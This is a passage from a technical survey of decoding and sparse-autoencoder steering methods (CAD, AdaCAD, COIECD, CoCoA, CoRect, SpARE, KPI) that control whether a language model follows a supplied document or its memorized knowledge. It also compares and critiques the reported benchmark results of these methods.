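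| | Without the document | With the document | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: document's answer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Conflict: memorized answer | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Agreement: the shared answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Agreement: any other answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The lower half of the table shows what the same formula does when the document and memory agree. The document supports the memorized answer but slightly lowers its probability, perhaps because the document mentions other names. CAD amplifies that drop, so the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.81. CAD would change nothing if the document had no effect on the probabilities, but prompts with and without the document rarely produce identical ones.

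A fall to 0.81 does no harm by itself, because the right answer still has the highest score. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the fraction can become very large for a token that was nearly impossible without the document. Suppose a stray word has a probability of one in a million without the document and one in a thousand with it. At $\alpha = 1$ its score is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is higher than the shared answer's 0.90 × 0.90/0.95 = 0.85. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the stray word scores only 0.03. A strength that works well on conflicts can therefore produce nonsense on questions that didn't need contrastive decoding.

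### What CAD achieved, and how well the result travels

Shi and colleagues tested eight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters from four families, OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, with $\alpha = 1$ for conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, the LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time under ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On MemoTrap, the test with altered proverbs, the same model rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. The gains on both tests grew with model size across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, which Shi and colleagues attribute to larger models relying more on memory. FLAN-T5, already trained to follow instructions, gained less. Its version with 11 billion parameters rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered Natural Questions (NQ).

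All six models without instruction training also did better with CAD on the untouched questions. But when four later groups ran CAD on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised scores on untouched NQ in some cases and lowered them in others.

| Study | Model | NQ: ordinary → CAD | Swapped answers: ordinary → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | LLaMA-13B | 22.3 → 33.6 | 11.7 → 36.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 46.5 → 46.8 | 61.7 → 68.8 |
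| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 44.3 → 37.9 | 54.9 → 80.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 46.5 → 30.4 | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-chat | 44.2 → 46.9 | 49.3 → 74.6 |

CAD helps on swapped answers in every study that tried them, by 7 to 26 points. On ordinary questions, the effect ranges from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 16. The strength can't explain the whole spread, since the groups of Shi, Wang and Jiang all used $\alpha = 1$. Prompts, formatting and the exact-match rule probably explain much of it. A base model that adds a sentence after the right answer fails exact match, and CAD can make this happen more or less often depending on how the prompt ends.

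The evidence that CAD improves summarization is also weaker than it first appeared. Shi and colleagues reported that CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factuality, from 76.8 to 87.8 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN-DM). Their baseline sampled from the most probable tokens. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *AdaCAD* that greedy decoding worked better than sampling on CNN-DM, and that CAD gave Llama-3-70B no advantage over this stronger baseline. On AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports the summary, the model scored 91.0 with CAD and 91.4 without. CAD did help on TofuEval, which asks for a summary of one topic in a long conversation, raising the score from 76.7 to 83.9. CAD may suit summaries of side topics because it boosts tokens that depend on the source.

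### Choosing the strength for each token

In most real collections of questions, the document contradicts the model's memory on some questions and agrees with it on others, and nobody labels which are which in advance. Later methods therefore try to work out whether a conflict exists from the model's predictions with and without the document.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, a method that classifies individual tokens as conflicting or non-conflicting. It assumes that a document that agrees with the model's memory is text the model could have written itself, and such text tends to stay within a narrow range of surprise. COIECD therefore measures each candidate token's surprise given the document, $-\log p_{\text{context}}(y)$, and subtracts the entropy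 of the prediction without the document, which is the average surprise expected there. It converts the differences into a distribution with softmax and sets two cut-offs, a quarter of the largest value and four times the smallest. Tokens between the cut-offs count as non-conflicting and the rest as conflicting. If only one token falls below the lower cut-off, COIECD treats it as non-conflicting, on the grounds that the model is then confident.

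The two groups get different scores. With $g(y) = \log p_{\text{context}}(y) - \log p_{\text{prior}}(y)$ for the change that the document made,

$$\text{score}(y) = \begin{cases}\log p_{\text{prior}}(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is non-conflicting}\\ \log p_{\text{context}}(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is conflicting}\end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments with $\alpha = 1$, which reduces the first line to $\log p_{\text{context}}(y)$, the ordinary score with the document in the prompt. They nevertheless describe that line as relying on memory. In these experiments, COIECD therefore applies CAD to the tokens it flags and decodes the others normally.

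They split Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with what Llama-2-13B already knew. On the conflicting part, ordinary decoding scored 38.5%, CAD 40.5% and COIECD 39.9%. On the rest, the scores were 73.1%, 67.5% and 72.4%. COIECD thus kept a good part of CAD's small gain on the conflicting part and avoided most of its loss on the rest. When a search system supplied the passages for questions the model could not answer alone, COIECD scored about the same as ordinary decoding (16.84% against 16.80%), and CAD scored slightly lower. COIECD's detector also seems to miss conflicts in larger models. Wang and colleagues measured Llama-3-70B at 51.6% on NQ-Swap with ordinary decoding and 50.8% with COIECD.

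AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps CAD's formula but recomputes $\alpha$ at every token as the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two predictions:

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{prior}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{context}}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{prior}} + p_{\text{context}}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)}$ measures how far $p$ lies from the midpoint $m$. The result is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the agreement example above, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.007, and the shared answer stays at 0.90. In the conflict example it is 0.14, which raises "Three" from 0.40 to only 0.49, so the model would still answer "Two". The method may therefore adjust too little when a document shifts the model's prediction without reversing it.

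The test results show the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues built NQ-Synth, a conflict-free counterpart to NQ-Swap, from 500 questions. They asked Llama-3-70B to answer each one from memory and wrote its answer into the passage, so that the document and the model's memory agree.

| Llama-3-70B | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
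| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

They also measured how much each method reordered the 20 most probable tokens. The rank correlation between CAD's ordering and the ordinary one was 0.56 on the conflicting questions and 0.57 on the others, so CAD changed the ranking about as much when there was no conflict to correct. For AdaCAD the correlations were 0.86 and 0.94. In one of their examples, a passage gives the number of steps to two levels of Toronto's CN Tower, and the question asks how many steps the tower has. Ordinary decoding gave the figure for the lower level, CAD produced a list of people who had climbed the stairs, and AdaCAD gave the reference answer.

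Across four base models and six question sets, AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by 2.4 points on average and CAD by 14.2. Nearly all of its gain over ordinary decoding comes from one set, NQ-Swap. On the other five, which include trivia, questions that need two documents, and arithmetic over tables, Llama-3-8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 62.9% with ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues also tuned CAD's strength separately for each of those five sets on 500 held-out questions, but tuned CAD averaged 59.2% and scored below ordinary decoding on every set. At least for this model, ordinary decoding was better than CAD when the supplied passages were good and conflicts were uncommon.

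The opening words of a summary tend to be generic, so the two predictions hardly differ and $\alpha_t$ starts near zero. Wang and colleagues therefore set a floor of 0.3 on $\alpha_t$ for summaries. With it, Llama-3-70B scored 85.1 on TofuEval, against 83.9 for CAD and 76.7 for ordinary decoding. The improvement over ordinary decoding was larger on marginal topics (61.2 to 75.8) than on main topics (81.6 to 88.1). Part of this improvement comes from the fixed minimum strength, not from the method's ability to detect conflict.

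### One formula for the family

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, rewrote these methods as points on a single line between memory and document:

$$q_\tau(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(y)^{\,1-\tau}\; p_{\text{context}}(y)^{\,\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory alone, and at $\tau = 1$ it decodes normally with the document in the prompt. Collecting the powers in CAD's formula gives $p_{\text{context}}^{1+\alpha}\,p_{\text{prior}}^{-\alpha}$, so CAD corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. AdaCAD uses $\tau = 1 + \alpha_t$, which lies between 1 and 2, and COIECD uses $\tau = \alpha$ for some tokens and $\tau = 1 + \alpha$ for others within the same step.

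Values between 0 and 1 *interpolate* between the model's memory and its prediction with the document. Jiang and colleagues prove that each such value gives the distribution closest to memory among all those within some fixed distance of the prediction with the document. Values above 1 *extrapolate*, giving the distribution that best balances closeness to the document's prediction against distance from memory, and the formula doesn't limit how far from memory it can move.

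The line is straight in a precise sense. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the logarithm of their odds changes by the same amount for each unit of $\tau$:

$$\log\frac{q_\tau(a)}{q_\tau(b)} = (1-\tau)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{prior}}(a)}{p_{\text{prior}}(b)} + \tau\,\log\frac{p_{\text{context}}(a)}{p_{\text{context}}(b)}$$

In the World Cup example, the log-odds of "Three" over "Two" are −2.94 at $\tau = 0$ and −0.41 at $\tau = 1$. They rise by 2.54 per unit of $\tau$ and cross zero at $\tau = 1.16$, so any CAD strength above 0.16 changes the answer, and AdaCAD's strength of 0.14 is slightly too low to do so.

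Jiang and colleagues conclude that when the document is right and memory wrong, the answer flips at some $\tau$ below 1. But this follows from their definition of the case, which requires the model to already prefer the right answer once it has the document, so ordinary decoding gets those questions right. CAD is meant for questions like the World Cup one, where the model still prefers its memorized answer after reading the document, and only a $\tau$ above 1 can correct those.

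Their account of why strong contrast damages answers is more convincing. The linear extrapolation applies to every pair of tokens, including "carry on writing" and "stop here". If the document makes carrying on slightly more likely after a complete answer, extrapolation enlarges that preference until the model can't stop. On questions where document and memory agreed, raising $\tau$ from 0.75 to 2 cut exact match from 82% to 21% for Llama-3-8B, from 87% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 25% for Mistral-7B. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama copied a whole sentence from the passage about Sudan instead of giving only the name. Qwen stopped early and wrote "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Mistral produced strings of underscores and scraps of web boilerplate, which look like the stray word in the arithmetic above. Exact match counts all three as failures, although Llama's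 sentence contained the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues also propose their own decoder, which lowers $\tau$ below 1 when the model is less confident with the document than without it, so that it can favor memorized knowledge over a false passage.

### CoCoA, and a formula that doesn't fit its results

The largest gains in this family belong to Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*. They argue that Jensen–Shannon divergence misses subtle conflicts, and they replace it with three signals. One is the Rényi divergence $D_t$, another distance between the two predictions, tuned to give more weight to unlikely tokens. Another is the entropy gap $\Delta H_t$, which measures how much more certain the document makes the model. The last is the margin $m_t$ between the two most probable tokens with the document in the prompt. A weight $\lambda_t$ then blends the two predictions as $p_{\text{context}}^{\lambda_t}\,p_{\text{prior}}^{1-\lambda_t}$.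 Slightly rearranged, its formula is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{m_t^{\,z}\,(1-s_t)}{m_t^{\,z}\,(1-s_t) + s_t}, \qquad s_t = \sigma\big(D_t + \gamma\,\Delta H_t + \delta\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma = 1$, $z = 5$ and a tiny $\delta$ are constants.

On the same six question sets and with Wang and colleagues' evaluation scripts, Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA averaged 77.9% with Llama-3-70B, against 68.7% for AdaCAD and 66.5% for ordinary decoding. On the paired test above, CoCoA scored 80.8% with conflict and 86.6% with agreement, which would match CAD under conflict and AdaCAD under agreement. On five long-answer question sets, its average faithfulness score with Llama-3.1-8B was 57.7, compared with 55.9 for AdaCAD and 52.6 for ordinary decoding. GPT-4o with ordinary decoding scored 82.3.

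The published formula can't easily produce the conflict results. $\lambda_t$ falls as $s_t$ rises, so a stronger conflict lowers the weight on the document, although Khandelwal and colleagues describe the opposite. In the World Cup example, the formula gives a $\lambda_t$ of about 0.0004 and leaves "Three" at 0.05, its probability without the document. Making $\lambda_t$ rise with $s_t$ would not be enough, because $\lambda_t$ can't exceed 1 and the blend therefore always lies between memory and ordinary decoding. If "Two" is more likely than "Three" under both, it is also more likely under any blend of them. Yet the reported NQ-Swap score for Llama-3-8B rose from 47.8% to 79.2%.

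Jiang and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They found that CoCoA's public code adds CAD's contrast term on top of the blend and fixes $\lambda_t$ at 0.5. This gives $\tau = 1.5$ at every token, which is CAD with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no adaptation. If the published numbers came from that code, they are weak evidence that the three signals help. It isn't certain that they did, because Khandelwal and colleagues also report that removing any one of the signals lowered accuracy.

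When Jiang and colleagues ran CoCoA, it scored below ordinary decoding on average for all four of their base models. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 31.6% to 22.2% on Natural Questions and from 54.4% to 39.0% on TriviaQA. These runs don't strictly replicate the CoCoA study, in which ordinary decoding with the same model scored 85.7% on TriviaQA, and the group was promoting a competing method. Still, CoCoA's figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

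All of these decoders make two predictions for every token they generate, one with the document and one without it. According to Yuan and colleagues, this takes twice the computation of ordinary decoding. The decoders also need the model's full list of token probabilities. Commercial services often return only text, as Wang and colleagues point out for GPT-4, so an outside developer can't apply these methods to such models.

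### CoRect: using the contrast to correct the hidden states

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, use the same comparison but intervene earlier, inside the network. They first used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream after each layer, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. In 282 of 500 Natural Questions items with a knowledge conflict, the correct answer was the top token at some layer but not in the final output. It disappeared in the later layers in 154 of these cases and only at the last step in the other 128. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of a television series, the correct token led in the middle layers, but the model answered 5. They call this *parametric suppression* and attribute it to the feed-forward blocks of the deep layers, where they think memorized facts enter the stream.

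CoRect repairs each token in two stages. The first picks a target token:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, and again on the instruction alone, without the document or the question.
2. At each of the last several layers, read off how much the full prompt raised the log-probability of every token, and average over those layers.
3. Among the tokens with the highest averages, add a bonus for those that appear in the prompt and that the last layer's attention heads are attending to. The best total becomes the target.

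In the second stage CoRect looks for feed-forward blocks that push against the target. Let $w$ be the vector that the output step uses to score the target token, and $u_l$ the output of the block at layer $l$. If $u_l^\top w$ is negative, the block lowers the target's score, and CoRect adds the correction

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the correction cancels the block's opposition exactly. A larger value turns the opposition into support.

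Ma and colleagues tested four models on six question sets: Natural Questions, NQ-Swap, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, the table arithmetic set TabMWP, and the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. The figures are average exact-match scores.

| Model | Ordinary | CAD | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
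| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 40.1 | 50.8 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 53.5 |

CoRect has the best average for every model, but on NQ-Swap, where conflict is strongest, it scored about the same as CAD, with 80.2% to CAD's 79.4% for Qwen and 79.3% to CAD's 80.1% for Llama 3. CoRect's advantage comes mainly from questions without a planted falsehood, such as table arithmetic, where it reached 70.6% with Qwen and CAD reached 58.9%. In this study CAD beats ordinary decoding on average for all four models, unlike in Wang's and Jiang's experiments. Three of these models are chat or instruction-tuned versions, which may be less prone to running on.

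Ma and colleagues tested summarization with Llama-3-8B. On TofuEval, AlignScore rose from 43.7 with ordinary decoding to 57.1 with AdaCAD and 69.5 with CoRect. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, CoRect raised it from 77.7 to 83.3, while CAD lowered it to 67.0. The gain on CNN-DM was small, from 91.5 to 92.9.

They also tried skipping the second stage and outputting the target token directly, which lowered accuracy for all the models. When asked who sang a duet with Olivia Newton-John, the model wrote "Ciff Richard" this way, while the corrected hidden states produced "Cliff Richard". After the hidden states are adjusted, later computation can still override a poor target, which seems to be an advantage over forcing a token.

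The results give weaker support to the suppression explanation behind the method. The correction is designed to raise the target's score whatever caused the blocks to lower it, so it would help whenever the first stage picks good targets. The logit lens has the same limit as the probes in the earlier studies, because an answer that leads at a middle layer may have been only a passing candidate. Ma and colleagues also accept that some of the shifts they counted could be legitimate reasoning. CoRect is slower than ordinary decoding because it needs several passes and must read the residual stream at many layers. Ma and colleagues note that reusing stored computation between passes reduces the delay, but they give no measurement of the delay when discussing the method's limits.

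## Experiments that edit sparse-autoencoder features

CoRect pushes the hidden state toward one answer token, which it must first predict. An edit could instead push the hidden state toward using either the document or memory, and let the model retrieve the answer from that source. This requires a part of the activation that tracks the choice of source and little else. Attention heads are poor candidates because the same head can support either source depending on the passage. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break an activation into much smaller parts, and several groups have used those parts to control the choice.

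### Splitting an activation into features

In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and each number seems to help represent many unrelated things. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe a common explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in the vector and fits in more concepts than the vector has entries. The directions would then have to overlap, so an edit aimed at one concept could disturb others.

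An SAE is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It encodes the activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, then decodes the list into a vector $\hat h$ that should match $h$ as closely as possible:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i + b$$

ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one *feature*, and $f_i$ is the direction that this feature adds to the vector when it is active. The constant $b$ is the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following sum small:

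$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a very large dictionary. Some SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest values. The SAEs for Llama-3-8B have 131,072 features, 32 times the length of the activation vector. They are trained on ordinary text with no labels for knowledge conflicts, so researchers have to find out afterwards which features relate to the choice of source.

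### How SpARE builds its edit

SpARE (Sparse Auto-Encoder-based Representation Engineering) is the method of Zhao and colleagues. It uses an existing SAE and involves no further training of the model:

1. Ask the model questions with passages that contradict its memory. The three worked examples (demonstrations) at the start of the prompt have passages that agree with memory, so they don't hint at which source to prefer.
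2. Sort the cases into those where the model gave the document's answer and those where it gave the memorized one.
3. At a chosen layer, encode the vector at the last position of each prompt with the SAE, and average each feature's activation within each group.
4. Rank the features by how much they reveal about the choice, and keep the top of the ranking.
5. Assign each remaining feature to the source whose group has the higher average, and store that average as its target.

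The ranking in step 4 uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For feature $Z_i$ and choice $Y$, which is either document or memory, it is

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose a feature is active on 80 of 100 prompts where the model followed the document and on 20 of 100 where it followed memory. Knowing whether the feature is active provides about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to predict the choice. A feature active on all 200 prompts provides no information. Mutual information doesn't show which source a feature is associated with, so step 5 compares the averages.

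Zhao and colleagues keep enough top features to cover a fixed share of the total mutual information, 7% for Llama-3-8B and 1% for Gemma-2-9B. In layer 24 of Gemma this left 42 features for the document and 18 for memory. This gives two target lists, $z_C$ for the document and $z_M$ for memory, with zeros for every other feature.

To steer the model toward the document, SpARE encodes the current activation and works out how much of each memory feature to remove and how much of each document feature to add:

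$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\; z_{M,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{C,i} - z_i,\; 0)$$

The minimum prevents SpARE from removing more of a feature than is there, and the maximum prevents it from adding to a feature that has already reached its target. Swapping $z_C$ and $z_M$ steers toward memory. SpARE then decodes only these two amounts and adds their difference to the original activation, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

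$$h' = h + \alpha\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big)$$

where $g$ is the SAE's decoder. Only the vector at the last position of the prompt changes.

In a toy case with one feature per source, the document feature has a target of 4 and the memory feature has a target of 2.

| | Document feature now | Memory feature now | Amount added to document feature | Amount removed from memory feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
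| Prompt A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

SpARE makes a substantial edit on prompt A. On prompt B, the document feature is already above its target, so SpARE adds nothing to it and removes only the small amount of memory activity present.

Suppose the activation for prompt A is (1.2, 5.1, 0.8), with the document feature pointing along the first coordinate and the memory feature along the second. With $\alpha = 2$, SpARE adds 6 to the first coordinate and subtracts 4 from the second, which gives (7.2, 1.1, 0.8). The third coordinate doesn't change because neither feature has a component along it.

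### Why SpARE decodes only the difference

Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the feature list and decoding all of it into a new activation, but accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the toy case, the edited list (4, 3) decodes to (4, 3, 0), which loses the 0.8 because no feature represents it. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, measured this loss in real activations, using several public SAEs and prompts in which a software tool's output contradicts the model's memory. The reconstructions missed 23% to 34% of the variance in Gemma 2's activations and 41% to 51% in Llama 3.1's. Some of those SAEs were trained on a base model and run on its instruction-tuned version, which adds to the error. SpARE's edit keeps the part of the original vector that the SAE can't represent.

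Adding the difference to $h$ directly also lets $\alpha$ take any positive value. Editing the features themselves would limit it, because a feature's activation can't be negative, and on prompt B an edit with $\alpha = 2$ would take the memory feature from 0.5 to −0.5. Zhao and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on held-out questions and settled on 2 for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Llama-2-7B. For Gemma-2-9B, they used 3 to steer toward the document and 1.8 to steer toward memory.

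### Before and after, in both directions

The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, before and after the edit. The third column scores the document's answers when SpARE steers toward the document, and the fourth scores memorized answers when it steers toward memory.

| Model | Test | Document's answer | Memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 42.7 → 77.7 | 26.6 → 47.5 |
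| Llama-2-7B | NQ-Swap | 41.7 → 69.3 | 22.2 → 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 46.0 → 73.8 | 26.3 → 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | MacNoise | 69.4 → 92.2 | 19.0 → 30.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MacNoise | 62.4 → 87.3 | 22.4 → 35.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise | 59.3 → 88.0 | 17.1 → 35.5 |

The edit works in both directions on all three models, and in this study it also beat contrastive decoding and demonstrations that favour one source. It gains 23 to 35 points toward the document but only 12 to 22 toward memory. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a general preference for the document, which makes switching to memory harder. Missing knowledge may also contribute, since an edit cannot bring back a fact the model never learned. They describe checking that the model could answer without a passage only for the 128 questions they held out from each dataset.

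Zhao and colleagues repeated each run with five sets of demonstrations in the prompt. The unedited Llama-3-8B's document score on NQ-Swap had a deviation of 8.4 points, so the starting scores are less certain than they look. With SpARE the deviation was 1.2 points, which means the score depended much less on the choice of demonstrations.

SpARE does more than switch the model from its memorized answer to the document's. Before the edit, Llama-3-8B gave the document's answer to 42.7% of NQ-Swap questions and the memorized answer to 26.6%. SpARE raised the share of document answers to 77.7%. Converting every memorized answer would have raised it only to 69.3%, so at least 8 points must come from questions where the unedited model gave neither answer. The same calculation leaves a gain in all six rows of the table, and for Gemma on MacNoise it is nearly 12 points. In some of these cases, the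 unedited model may have already answered from the passage in wording that failed the exact match. In others, the edit may have corrected a wrong answer.

### Ablations and the choice of layers

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the edit on NQ-Swap. The first dropped the minimum and maximum, applied the same change to every prompt, and scored about the same as no edit. The second only removed features of the unwanted source and scored zero for both the document's answer and the memorized one. The third only added features of the wanted source and did worse than the unedited model.

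Zhao and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign that removal erases the original behaviour, and conclude that the method needs both halves. The published formula suggests a simpler explanation. The decoder $g$ includes a constant $b$, which cancels in the full edit because it is added once and subtracted once. With only one half of the edit, the formula adds or subtracts $\alpha b$, and in many SAEs $b$ lies near the average activation. A shift of that size could break the model's answers whatever the features did. This explanation doesn't apply if the ablation code omits $b$, but it is a reason not to treat the zero as proof that removal works as intended.

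The main results come from editing several layers at once: layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, 12 to 15 of Llama-2-7B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Single-layer edits work best in the middle of the network. Zhao and colleagues didn't try other layers in Llama-2-7B because no public SAEs existed for that model.

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chose layers differently, by training a small autoencoder on each layer's activations and scoring how well its codes separated the two behaviours. For Llama-3-8B, this added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SpARE's four. Applying the same SAE edit to all seven layers raised the document score on NQ-Swap from 77.7% to 80.2% and the memory score from 47.5% to 49.3%. On MacNoise, the document score rose by 0.6 points and the memory score by 1.9. These scores vary by up to 1.6 points between sets of demonstrations, so the extra layers help a little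 at most, and SpARE's four middle layers produce nearly all of the effect in this model.

### Key Path Identification

SpARE edits dozens of features in each layer. To test whether it needs them all, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, individually added the document features in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using 200 development questions. Most features corrected few answers, but a handful each corrected more on their own than SpARE did with its whole set. The most useful feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information, so SpARE can include it only by also including the less useful features ranked above it.

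The cause, on their account, is that mutual information measures correlation. A feature that drives the choice becomes active because features in earlier layers activate it, and the same earlier features may activate bystanders too. The bystanders then rise and fall with the choice without influencing it, and adding them to the edit contributes noise. Key Path Identification (KPI) tries to separate the two by testing which features activate which others:

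1. In each of a range of layers, 18 to 36 for Gemma-2-9B, take the ten document features with the highest mutual information.
2. Add one of them, $u$, to the activation on ten questions. For every feature $v$ in the same layer and the later ones, measure the average rise in activation:

$$\bar\Delta_{u\to v} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(a_v^{(u)}(x) - a_v(x)\big)$$

3. In each of those layers, find the five features that rose most. Draw an arrow from $u$ to each of the five that is itself one of the candidates from step 1.
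4. Rank all candidates by the number of incoming arrows.
5. Add the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer of the feature that corrects the most answers is the *key layer*. Keep the top-ranked features in that layer and the layers before it, and drop the rest.

In step 2, $a_v(x)$ is the activation of $v$ on question $x$ in the unedited model, and $a_v^{(u)}(x)$ is its activation after adding $u$. Gemma has 190 candidates. If 12 of them each raise feature X when added, but only one raises feature Y, X ranks above Y. The idea is that a feature raised by many candidates probably causes much of the effect when SpARE adds the whole set at once. A plain count of arrows favours late layers, because a feature in layer 36 can receive arrows from 19 layers and a feature in layer 18 only from its own. The cut at the key layer is meant to correct for this.

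For Gemma-2-9B the key layer was 28, and KPI kept eight features for MacNoise and eleven for NQ-Swap. For the Llama models it kept 10 to 15. KPI's edit is simpler than SpARE's because it removes nothing and has no cap. It adds a fixed multiple of each feature's direction, which for Gemma is 0.9 times the feature's largest recorded activation. The strongest feature in layer 28 has a recorded maximum of 60.3, so the edit adds about 54 times its direction. As in SpARE, the edit changes only the last position of the prompt. Building Gemma's graph took 3.9 hours on one GPU.

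KPI works by only adding features, which seems to conflict with SpARE's addition-only version doing worse than no edit. Zhang and colleagues tried removing features in early experiments but found it less effective and harder to control. They attribute KPI's success to better feature selection. Another possible explanation is that KPI adds feature directions without the decoder's constant term, which may have harmed SpARE's addition-only version.

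Zhang and colleagues also found that the main feature in layer 28 makes most heads in the next key layer attend more strongly to the words in the passage that contain the answer. A strong feature in layer 24 has the same effect on that later layer, but it often reduces attention to those words in the layer directly after its own. They infer that such early features work by activating later ones. Some features in neighbouring layers also point in nearly the same direction as the main feature, and adding the main feature's direction a few layers early works about as well as adding it in layer 28. A single direction, added at any of several layers, thus seems to produce much of the steering effect.

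### How much better the small set is

Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had first answered from memory instead of from the supplied document. They measured how often the model switched to the document's answer, using another language model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge. Unedited models score between 0% and 3% because the test includes only questions they had already failed.

| Model | Test | SpARE | KPI |
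|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MacNoise | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MacNoise | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise | 43.0 | 75.8 |

KPI scores higher in every row. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%, or about 10 points. More than half of the total gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, and the other five rows gain under 6 points on average. The two smallest gains, 4.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap, are hard to tell from noise with 200 test questions per run.

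The large Gemma gain may come more from the choice of layers than from the small number of features. For SpARE, Zhang and colleagues used the six Gemma layers from the original study, 23 to 25 and 29 to 31. Five of KPI's eight features for MacNoise are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE skips. The other three, in layers 24 and 25, are on the list of document features that Zhao and colleagues published for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues also attribute SpARE's low score here to its layers. They argue that a large feature set makes it hard to see which layers matter, so the two explanations are connected. Running SpARE's full ranking on layers 24 to 28 would show how much of the gap remains.

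Testing only on questions the unedited model got wrong also makes the gains look larger than they would be in use. In the SpARE experiments, the unedited Gemma gave the memorized answer to about 17% of MacNoise questions. If KPI corrects 76% of those and SpARE 43%, the difference over the whole set is between 5 and 6 percentage points. Such a test also can't show whether editing damages answers that were already right. Zhang and colleagues checked this separately, on passages without a conflict, and found less damage from KPI than from SpARE.

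Their most informative test reuses the settings from NQ-Swap and MacNoise on all of FaithEval's counterfactual questions, without filtering them by the model's first response. The passages for these questions contain long arguments for a false answer.

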